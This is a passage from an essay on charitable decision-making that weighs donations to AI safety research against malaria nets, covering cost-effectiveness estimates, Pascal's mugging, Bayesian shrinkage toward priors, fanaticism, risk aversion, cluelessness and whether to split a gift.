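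In 2025, an evaluator for Manifund spent about 20 hours trying to estimate the cost-effectiveness of further donations to AI safety nonprofits. The evaluator first sorted more than 50 groups by how they hoped to help, separating those that check whether AI is safe to release from those that try to make it safer. The evaluator then narrowed the search to technical and policy groups concerned with making superintelligent AI safer. That left 13, of which six were actively seeking donations. The evaluator couldn't say how to rank even those six and published no estimate for any of them.

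As an outsider, the evaluator also couldn't tell why Open Philanthropy had funded one group on the list and not others, or whether the others had applied. Manifund had supported one of the groups, Timaeus, several months before Open Philanthropy did.

Chen and Marcus Abramovitch later published a cost-effectiveness analysis of people who make YouTube videos about AI safety. In April 2026 Chen said that Manifund had no other such analyses planned.

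### How evaluators choose between AI safety groups

Most evaluators avoid the formula and compare groups with each other. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, the blogger thezvi (2025) describes organisations one by one after three rounds of recommending grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2021 he struggled to find worthy applications, but by 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could support. This kind of judgement can help a donor avoid a weak group, and it uses knowledge she could not quickly gather herself. But a list of the best AI nonprofits would look much the same whether averting a microdoom cost them $1 million or $1 billion, so it can't help her choose between AI research and bed nets.

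She can also give to a fund and let its staff choose. Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund raised $20 million in its first nine months and gave $11.1 million of it to 18 organisations. Longview says it uses cost-effectiveness estimates, but it offers its report on the fund's grants to people thinking of giving more than $100,000. The donor with $10,000 has to trust the staff without it. Sempere warns against treating other funders as the standard. He says the Long-Term Future Fund tended to spend around an hour on each grant, and if funders all defer to one another, nobody may have looked closely.

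A donor can check a group's track record: papers that other researchers build on, tests that companies run, and former trainees who now do good work. Sempere recommends estimating these intermediate results and adjusting for quality. He opposes scoring groups on a checklist, because a group with twice the points of another may do ten times as much good, or less good. Past results are also little help in judging a new group, and they don't show what a paper or a trainee is worth in microdooms.

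*Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026) instead describes asking forecasters to estimate the chance that, by the end of 2028, a named outsider will take a costly and publicly documented step that relies on a project's new work. The same question suits projects as different as lobbying and laboratory research, and in 2029 anyone can check which forecasts were right. That gives AI research some of the feedback it lacks. However, the forecasts measure influence, which may not reduce risk, since an AI company might adopt a method because it makes models more profitable. A donor could use the forecast as one input to the formula, but she would still have to supply R and the share of R that the method removes.

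Neel Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher, suggested in reply to Trazzi that evaluators state their assumptions and then estimate what an extra $1 million would do if those assumptions were true. Of these methods, only this one helps directly with the choice between causes, because a donor can pick the worldview closest to her own and see whether research or the benchmark comes out ahead. Rethink Priorities offers a short online quiz, the Donor Compass, that does this with its model. One user otherwise liked the quiz but could not tell what a setting of 20% or 50% meant on a slider for the priority of AI risk. A donor who doesn't understand the question can't learn much from the answer. She may do better to fill in the five inputs herself and see which would have to change before she gave to the other charity.

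## Whether to act on small and uncertain probabilities

Suppose the donor has estimated the five inputs, and AI research looks better than malaria nets. Her $10,000 will still almost certainly make no difference to whether a catastrophe happens. At the break-even price of $41 million per microdoom, it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about one in four billion, and that figure is mostly guesswork. She may therefore worry that the chance of making a difference is too small to act on, or that she has no good reason to believe the estimate.

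### Mugging or voting

Critics often say donors to AI risk research fall for Pascal's mugging, like someone who gives a stranger five dollars because the stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people by magic.

The mugger's story is wildly improbable, though, whereas many experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at several percent. Only the chance that one gift prevents it is minute, and one person's chance of making the difference is also minute in many things that people do together. Carey's *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* quotes Rob Wiblin's estimate that a volunteer on a US presidential campaign has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of swinging the result. People may doubt that volunteering is worth the time, but Wiblin has never heard anyone dismiss it just because it combines a low probability with a high payoff.

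Voting works in a similar way. In an election with n voters, the chance of casting the deciding vote is very roughly 1/n, and the result affects about n people. In a bigger country a vote is less likely to decide the result but would help more people if it did, so its expected benefit stays about the same.

*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggests that nobody should dismiss a probability of one in a million or more as a Pascal's mugging. People admire pilots who train for engine failure, though jet engines fail only about once in 400,000 flight hours. The donor's probability of one in four billion is about 4,000 times smaller than the one-in-a-million threshold. But 4,100 gifts like hers would together reach it, and it would be odd if each donor had to ignore a chance that all of them together should take seriously. The post therefore uses a looser test, that the probability reaches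 one in a million on at least one reasonable way of grouping the actions.

A weakness of the comparison with voting is that enough votes are certain to win an election, whereas a thousand more gifts to a research programme achieve nothing if it rests on a mistake. The donor should therefore consider the chance that the field as a whole makes the difference.

Yudkowsky judged MIRI in this way and refused to rest the case for it on tiny probabilities. When a critic said that a talk about MIRI's work did so, he promised to disown the talk's argument if it put friendly AI's chance of saving the world at 1 in 2,000 or less. The speaker had multiplied four estimates: an 80% chance that people ever build AI, an 80% chance that AI without safeguards kills everyone, a 40% chance that people manage the safeguards, and a 30% chance that current work is the reason. The result is about 7%, which Yudkowsky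 compared to a new internet company's odds of success. He added that each dollar's share of any large effort is bound to be tiny.

The hopeful donor of the previous section thinks the field removes 20% of a 6% risk, or 1 in 83, which easily meets Yudkowsky's standard. The sceptical donor thinks it removes 2% of a 0.5% risk, or 1 in 10,000, which does not meet it, though both probabilities are far larger than those in Pascal's mugging.

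### Matthews, Alexander and the extra zeroes

Some people have nevertheless made the argument that Yudkowsky disowned. At an effective altruism conference at Google in August 2015, the journalist Dylan Matthews kept hearing that even a very small chance of reducing AI risk beats fighting poverty, because 10⁵² future people are at stake. He wrote about the conference for Vox, in an article that NextBillion reposted as *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). The blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) excerpts the article, including this argument. Matthews objected that the same logic would justify paying a wizard who offers to prevent extinction with a spell.

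Matthews also objected that people make these probabilities up. Donating $1,000 to MIRI might lower the risk by 10⁻¹⁷, which would save an expected 10³⁵ lives, or by something like 10⁻⁶⁶, which would save less than a trillionth of a life. He had no faith that anyone could tell which.

Alexander (2015), in *Stop Adding Zeroes*, argued that the chance of a donation helping is clearly higher than 10⁻⁶⁶, because nothing anyone seriously considers is that unlikely. He imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when, in the same second, a tornado sucks him up, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. The researcher has also won the lottery twice in a row, and the next presidential election is a tie between Trump and Sanders. Alexander put the chance of all this at about 10⁻⁶⁵, so anyone who proposes 10⁻⁶⁶ is claiming that a donation is ten times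 less likely to help than all of this is to happen.

Alexander is right about 10⁻⁶⁶, but his reply helps only a donor who counts vast numbers of future people. If a donor counts only the 8.2 billion people alive now, a $1,000 gift has to lower the risk by about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to do as much good as the nets. If it lowers the risk by 10⁻¹⁷, Matthews's more generous figure, the nets do over two million times as much good. The disputed range for this donor is perhaps 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹³, and an example about tornadoes cannot show that either end is absurd.

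Carey thought Matthews had confused deep uncertainty with deep scepticism, and that someone unsure whether AI is dangerous should guess closer to 50% than to zero. That is reasonable for a simple question such as whether people will ever build human-level AI, but not for estimating the effect of a $1,000 donation, because nobody starts by assuming a 50% chance that so small a sum will save the world.

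### Shrinking an estimate towards a prior

Karnofsky had already proposed a way to handle numbers that are more or less made up. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he argued that a donor should combine any estimate with a prior, meaning what she would have expected before seeing it. The less reliable the estimate, the closer she should stay to the prior.

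A website that ranks beers adds ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the site's average, to each beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews, which could easily be luck, then scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

For charities, Karnofsky assumed that both the prior and the error in the estimate follow bell curves. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. The best guess is a weighted average:

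weight on the estimate = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

Variance is the square of the spread, so if the error has twice the spread of the prior, its variance is four times as large and the estimate gets a weight of 1/5.

Cost-effectiveness varies by large factors, so it makes sense to adjust estimates toward a prior in powers of ten. Suppose an estimate puts AI research at 1,000 times the benchmark, which is three powers of ten. Suppose also that the donor's prior is centred on the benchmark, and that the estimate's error has twice the prior's standard deviation. The estimate then gets a weight of 1/(1 + 2²) = 1/5, so her best guess is 3 × 1/5 = 0.6 powers of ten, or about 4 times the benchmark. The adjustment is this large even though the estimate was as likely to be too low as too high.

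Under this method, the mugger can weaken his case by making a larger claim. Suppose values are measured in ordinary numbers rather than powers of ten, the prior is centred on zero with a spread of 1, and a claim of size X has an error of X. The adjusted value is then X/(X² + 1), which is slightly less than 1/X when X is large. A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 is worth about 0.001.

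Karnofsky did not want donors to run this formula, because he thought nobody could write down a good prior for charities. He used it to defend his preference for well-supported estimates, and trusted that preference more than the formula. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* similarly argues that, of two equal probabilities, a donor should be more hesitant to act on the one whose reasoning she is less sure of. Toby Ord agreed with Karnofsky about shrinking estimates, but commented that a bell curve is the wrong prior for cases like the mugger's. Ord also pointed out that some programmes do harm, which a scale of powers of ten can't represent.

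### What a different prior does

*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (Kaas, 2013) argues against Karnofsky's priors. MIRI paid for this reply, but readers can check its arguments themselves. Karnofsky's bell curve uses an ordinary scale rather than a logarithmic one, which makes very effective charities practically impossible. Yet vaccinating children in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving programmes in rich countries, a difference that such a curve would have ruled out in advance.

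Switching to powers of ten helps, but it makes the median differ from the average. If a charity is equally likely to be ten times as good as the benchmark or a tenth as good, the median equals the benchmark, but the average is about five times as good. A donor who wants to maximize the expected number of lives saved needs the average.

The table applies this to the estimate of 1,000 times the benchmark. In the first row, about two thirds of causes lie within a factor of three of the benchmark, and the estimate's error has a spread of a factor of ten. Each of the other rows changes one assumption.

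| Assumption | Median, compared with the benchmark | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Prior centred on the benchmark | 4 | 7 |
| Prior centred on a tenth of the benchmark | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| A second, independent estimate also gives 1,000 | 10 | 16 |
| 5% chance that AI research belongs to a class of causes with a spread of a factor of 100 | 6 | 590 |

In the last row, the prior has a fatter tail, which hardly changes the median but multiplies the average by more than 80. An estimate of 1,000 would be surprising for an ordinary cause but not for one in the wider class, so it raises the chance that AI research belongs to that class from 5% to 28%. Nearly all of the average comes from the possibility that it does.

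Kaas makes the point with a different prior. Suppose the share of charities that save at least X lives per $1 million is inversely proportional to X^1.5, and one in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives. Then one in a million saves at least 100,000. The better charity does 100 times as much good but is 1,000 times rarer, so the evidence for it only has to offset a factor of ten. If the share were inversely proportional to X, the greater benefit would fully offset the rarity, leaving nothing for the evidence to offset. If the share fell more slowly still, the donor would always favor the largest imaginable claims, as in Pascal's mugging.

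Kaas also warns against applying a prior twice. If the donor already accounted for most research failing when she chose a low value for the share of risk that research removes, she has used her prior and shouldn't shrink the result again.

A donor who has several independent estimates needs to shrink them less toward her prior, as the third row shows. In a second post on GiveWell's blog, Karnofsky gave this as a reason to examine a charity from several angles. This strengthens the case for AI research less than it might, because the published estimates of the cost of a microdoom draw on one another. Nick Beckstead pointed out in reply to Kaas that Karnofsky had claimed only that a tiny chance of a huge payoff isn't enough to make the case for existential risk, not that it is a poor cause. The table supports that modest conclusion. Which charity it favours depends on the prior the donor chooses,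 and the record of past charities doesn't show whether AI research belongs in the wider class.

### Fanaticism

A donor may trust her probabilities and still refuse to let a small chance of an enormous benefit decide where her money goes. Fanaticism is the view that a gamble with any chance of success, however small, is better than any certain option if the prize is large enough.

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor who has $2,000. Spending it on bednets would certainly save one life. Spending it on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, would almost certainly achieve nothing, but it might let infinitely many happy minds exist in the far future. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson admits that favoring the research goes against his own intuition, but he thinks every way of avoiding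 that conclusion is worse.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why it is hard to avoid. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives her ten years with a probability of 99.9%, and she accepts. He then offers 100 years at a probability 0.1% lower, and so on. Each swap seems worth taking because it multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability only slightly. She dies that night after 50,000 swaps, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working.

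She can accept the last ticket, which is reckless. She can refuse one of the swaps no matter how large its prize is, which seems timid. Or she can deny that A must be better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C.

People who choose timidity usually put an upper limit on value, so that extra years eventually add almost nothing. The value of an action then depends on how close the world already is to the limit. Whether to fund research today could therefore depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, which the research can't affect. Wilkinson adds that a timid donor might have to refuse the gamble until historians reported on some remote civilisation, even though she knew she would prefer the gamble whatever they found.

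Recklessness has its own problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite good, however tiny, above every finite good. It also conflicts with plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another. Wilkinson responds to the intuition against fanaticism by arguing that people judge small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million.

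Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, is not persuaded by the cases about remote civilisations, because the general principles behind them also conflict with fanaticism. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, advises setting the theory aside when values become huge. According to a forum *Summary* of his *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney thinks sceptics of fanaticism should allow people to take or refuse gambles on small probabilities of huge value, rather than forbid them.

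A donor can prefer AI research without settling this question. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious inputs, a $10,000 gift lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in 10 billion. If she limits the value of preventing extinction to a trillion lives, the gift is still worth 100 lives, about 50 times the benchmark. It equals the benchmark if her limit is about 20 billion lives. If research is a million times less effective than Greaves and MacAskill assume, she has to value preventing extinction at more than 2 × 10¹⁶ lives to prefer it, and her case begins to depend on something like fanaticism.

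### Aversion to risk and to making no difference

Many people dislike risk even when the expected value is good. A donor who dislikes risk in how the world turns out should probably give more to AI risk research, for the same reason that people insure their houses. Extinction is among the worst outcomes, and the research is meant to make it less likely. The conclusion reverses if she thinks a surviving humanity might fill the future with suffering, which would be worse than extinction.

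She may instead dislike the risk that her own gift achieves nothing. At $5,000 per life, a $10,000 gift for nets saves two people on average and, if the deaths it might prevent are independent, has about an 86% chance of saving at least one. Even at break-even, the same gift to AI research has a one in four billion chance of preventing a catastrophe.

This aversion can easily outweigh everything else in the calculation. Suppose she values a gift by the square root of the number of lives it saves, so that saving four people counts twice as much as saving one. Saving two people for certain with nets is then worth 1.4, and saving 8.2 billion is worth about 90,000. To match the nets, her $10,000 would have to avert about 16 microdooms, at roughly $640 each, whereas without the aversion a cost of $41 million per microdoom would be low enough. Almost no published estimate is as low as $640.

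This attitude is odd for someone whose aim is to help. Suppose ten people will die if a coin lands heads, and nobody will die if it lands tails. A donor can act so that nobody dies on heads but nine people die on tails. Acting is clearly better, because it replaces an even chance of ten deaths with an even chance of nine. But it also gives her an even chance of having caused nine deaths, and a donor who is averse enough to that risk will do nothing, protecting her own record even though acting would be better for the people she wants to help.

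### Cluelessness

So far we have assumed that the donor has a best guess. Cluelessness is the worry that she can't form one, because the long-run effects of a gift are too large to ignore, but she knows too little about them to weigh them.

In 2016 Greaves distinguished a harmless form of the problem from a serious one. Helping someone across the road changes whom they meet, and perhaps which people exist centuries from now. But there is no more reason to expect these effects to be good than bad, so the possibilities cancel out. The serious form arises when there are specific reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them against each other. AI risk research may prevent a catastrophe, but it may also speed up AI or make companies overconfident. The donor's inability to compare these effects doesn't mean they cancel out.

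Some philosophers think that in such cases she should consider every probability that fits the evidence, rather than pick one, and call one option better only if it is better on all of them. Mogensen showed that under this rule, a donor who cares about the long run can't say that the Against Malaria Foundation is a better choice than Make-A-Wish, which grants the wishes of sick children. Saving a child from malaria affects population, growth and politics for centuries, and on some reasonable probabilities the results are bad.

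So for a longtermist, the problem is at least as serious for benchmark charities as for AI research. With 10²⁴ future people at stake, a change of one in 10²⁰ in the probability of extinction is worth 10,000 lives, far more than the two that her $10,000 saves directly. Nobody can rule out that nets change the risk by that much, and nobody can say in which direction. Kaas mentions that economic growth might make the world more stable, or might bring dangerous technology before people can handle it.

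Kaas also tried to estimate one indirect benefit of saving lives, which is that it speeds up growth and so brings forward the settlement of space. If a country of 100 million people changes the date by one month, each person accounts for about 25 milliseconds. By the estimate he cites, even a year's delay is only about as bad as a one in several billion chance of extinction. He concluded that it would be a remarkable coincidence if saving lives in poor countries were also the best way to make the long-run future safe.

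If only people alive now count, cluelessness is a bigger problem for AI research than for bed nets. Trials show that nets prevent deaths, and most of the benefit comes within a few years. With a research project, the donor may be unsure whether it raises or lowers the risk to people alive now. If the probabilities she considers reasonable run from 10 microdooms averted to 2 microdooms caused, the rule doesn't let her call the project better or worse than nets.

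One reply is that the donor has to act anyway and has nothing better to go on than her best guess. Another, for which Greaves has expressed sympathy, is to choose work aimed directly at the long-run future, where the intended effect may be large enough to outweigh the unintended ones. That favours AI research over bed nets, provided the donor can tell whether the research helps.

In 2025 Jesse Clifton and colleagues proposed a rule called bracketing, under which a person sets aside the effects she is clueless about and acts on the rest. If she sets aside only the far future, she is left with the comparison at $41 million per microdoom. If she is also clueless about what AI research does for people alive now, the rule favors the nets, because only their direct effect remains. The result therefore depends on which effects she is clueless about. Rethink Priorities' 2026 model includes some worldviews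 that give distant effects no weight, so it does not produce a single answer.

### Dividing a gift between causes

An undecided donor may want to split her money between the causes. Large funders have a good reason to do this, because their grants use up the best opportunities, but small donors usually don't. AI risk research is expected to receive about $1.8 billion in 2026, so a $10,000 donation adds less than a thousandth of one percent. If her first dollar does more good in AI research than in bed nets, her last dollar does too, and she saves the most lives in expectation by giving all of it to research.

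The donor also doesn't need to split her money to balance overall spending between the two causes. Thousands of other donors have already divided their money between them, so she can give hers to whichever one they have neglected.

Splitting makes more sense if she distrusts the average itself. The table shows what her $10,000 would achieve under the hopeful and sceptical inputs from the previous section.

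| Gift | Lives saved if the hopeful inputs are right | Lives saved if the sceptical inputs are right |
|---|---|---|
| All to AI research | 39 | 0.02 |
| Half to each | 20.5 | 1 |
| All to nets | 2 | 2 |

Of the three gifts, only the equal split guarantees at least half of what the best choice would have achieved, whichever inputs are right. But if she gives the two columns even odds, splitting saves about 11 lives in expectation, while giving everything to research saves about 20. To justify splitting, she has to think that averaging the columns is a mistake, not just find it uncomfortable.

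A donor may also split her donation between the two charities if she agrees with Tarsney that she may take the gamble or refuse it, or if she is clueless in Mogensen's sense. If neither charity is better, she does nothing wrong by giving to both, but she gains nothing by it.

Some reasons for splitting donations concern the donor more than the people she helps. Alexander wrote that less than a third of his donations went to work on existential risk, and that he couldn't justify this, calling it "a sanity-preserving exception". Splitting may be sensible if the donor would otherwise lose heart and stop giving. Suppose she would give $10,000 a year for twenty years if half of it went to bed nets, which visibly help people, but would stop after five years if she funded only research. Splitting then puts $100,000 into research instead of $50,000, and another $100,000 into nets.
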